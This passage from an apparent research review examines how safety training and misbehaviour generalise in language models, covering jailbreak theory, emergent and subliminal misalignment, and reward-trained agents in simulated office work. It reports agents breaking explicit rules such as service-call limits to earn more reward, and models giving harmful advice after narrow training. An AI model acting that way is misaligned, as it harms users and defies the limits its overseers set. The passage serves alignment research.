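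Suppose C is 0.1, L is 2 and two jailbreaks both have ρ = 1. Suppose also that training completely covered the first jailbreak's surface change, while the second's is 30° away from what training covered. The bound is then 0.1 for the first jailbreak and about 1.09 for the second, nearly 11 times as high. A score based only on size would rate the two changes equally new, because they are equally large. Mahalanobis distance, which also depends on direction, would probably do better.

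The theory's main limitation is its condition that training must cover the surface variation in later inputs, because a developer cannot check this for a jailbreak that nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues did not measure any of these quantities, and the theory assumes that representations change linearly with meaning and surface.

An analysis of the models' written reasoning found that adding trick questions before safety training hardly changed how often the models correctly identified what a disguised request was asking for. But a safety rule governed the response before any harmful planning began 14 to 16 percentage points more often. The models already recognised many of the requests, and the extra training made them more likely to act on that recognition.

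The researchers ran each training configuration only once per model. About 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, and they did not repeat the training without that 1%. The models also learned from a copy of themselves that had hints about each trick, so the improvement may depend partly on this method.

### The same task or the same topic

Misbehaviour can also spread beyond its training data, so researchers can use it to study which similarities matter. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the topic and task of prompts separately. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising)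 to make 12 kinds of prompt. They trained a model on harmful responses to one kind, then tested it on all 12.

Misbehaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A model trained to give harmful medical tutoring, for example, would tend to tutor badly in finance as well. Misbehaviour also spread easily between some tasks, such as advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling a user directly what to do.

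With natural prompts, it is hard to tell whether two topics are more alike than two tasks, so the researchers repeated the experiment in an artificial language where they controlled both kinds of similarity. Misbehaviour remained substantial when only the topic changed, but fell sharply when the task changed, even between similar topics.

In a related experiment in natural language, topic still affected how often a model misbehaved. The model had learned from a teacher that gave harmful medical tutoring. It misbehaved on 65% of medical tutoring prompts and on 45% of finance tutoring prompts, which differed only in topic. The rate was 75% for medical advice and 26% for summaries about sport.

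Good behaviour spread much farther than bad behaviour. When the researchers retrained the misaligned models on good responses to almost any one kind of prompt, misbehaviour fell to near zero, whatever the original bad examples had been about. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models already had extensive safety training, which the harmful examples had only partly undone. If so, experiments that begin with a safety-trained model may overstate how far new safety training would generalise without that earlier training.

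In another of their experiments, a misaligned teacher supervised a student on correct, published solutions to mathematics problems, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Afterwards, the student misbehaved on 22% of medical and sports prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. The training text contained nothing harmful and was unrelated to the test prompts, so the increase must have come from the teacher's probabilities, which a novelty score based on the text would not reflect.

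### Permissions that change during a task

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied safety in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents were based on a model with four billion parameters and did simulated office work under explicit rules, such as a limit on calls to an outside service. Breaking a rule could earn more reward than any permitted approach. One agent was trained on the ordinary reward alone, while another also lost a point for any run in which it broke a rule.

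Both agents trained on tasks about limited resources. Shen then tested them on a different problem, in which the rules for checking a product change after it has passed a check. The agent must get a new report before releasing the product, even though the product is fine. In 64 attempts each, the agent trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the other agent. Both did all the required work.

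The advantage ranged from 12.5 to 50 percentage points when Shen moved the same problem to settings such as a warehouse and a financial office, and was 10.9 points when a task combined changing evidence with changing permissions. In the opposite direction, an agent trained on checking software repairs, with the penalty, later committed profitable violations in fewer runs of a resource task (27.4%, compared with 45.2%).

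The resource tasks and the release tasks have different tools and goals, but the training may have carried over because both require the agent to check whether something is still allowed before acting. A change in permission can reverse the right action while leaving most of the input the same. Slutzky and colleagues associate this kind of abrupt change with poor transfer, but their students only imitated a teacher, whereas Shen's agents learned from the consequences of their own violations.

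Training on reward alone made the agent less safe, so part of the penalty's advantage may come from preventing that harm. On paired tests of a resource task, the original model finished without breaking a rule in 73% of restricted attempts, compared with 25% for the agent trained on reward alone and 92% for the agent trained with the penalty. The gap between the two trained agents therefore overstates how much safer the penalty-trained agent was than the original model. Shen also stated the rules in every task, so the results don't show whether an agent would respect a rule it had to infer.

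### Surface distance and shared structure

The next table compares the main experiments. Most entries under "Shared underneath" are interpretations that the researchers or a reader could offer after seeing the results. Almost any two tasks have something in common, so it is easy to find a shared reason or structure after training has carried over. Shared structure can be used to measure novelty only if someone specifies it before the test, as Askin and colleagues did when they set the similarity of topics and tasks in their artificial language.

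| Study | Surface distance from training to test | Shared underneath | Did the behaviour carry over? | How the researchers judged distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Near: new scenarios, same question format | Choices by AIs in high-stakes situations | Yes, almost fully | Own judgement |
| Korbak and colleagues | Near to far: questions, chat, agents | Some of the same subjects, such as deception | Clearly on questions, inconsistently on chat, not on average for agents | Own judgement |
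| Kutasov and colleagues, similar dilemmas | Near for the dilemmas, far for the audit | The same temptations in the dilemmas | Yes on the dilemmas with better responses, no on the audit | Own judgement |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | Far: advice to users, then action by an agent | Ethical reasoning | Yes, including on the audit | Own judgement |
| Li and colleagues | Far: short conversations, then an email agent | Reasons to accept replacement | Yes, when documents came first | Own judgement |
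| Google DeepMind | Far: single questions, then long conversations and agents | The same traits | Yes, by varying amounts | A list of differences for each test |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health only | Far: health conversations, then coding and deception | Possibly honesty | Yes on 17 of 19 tests | Own judgement, with health data kept separate |
| Wang and colleagues | Far: trick questions, then jailbreaks | A misleading surface | Mostly, and more consistently with safety examples | A formula, but no measurements |
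| Askin and colleagues | Varied: topic and task changed separately | The task | Misbehaviour followed the task more than the topic, and good behaviour spread widely | Similarity set in advance in an artificial language |
| Shen | Far: resource limits, then changing evidence | Checking what is still allowed | Yes, by varying amounts | Different task rules, but no score |
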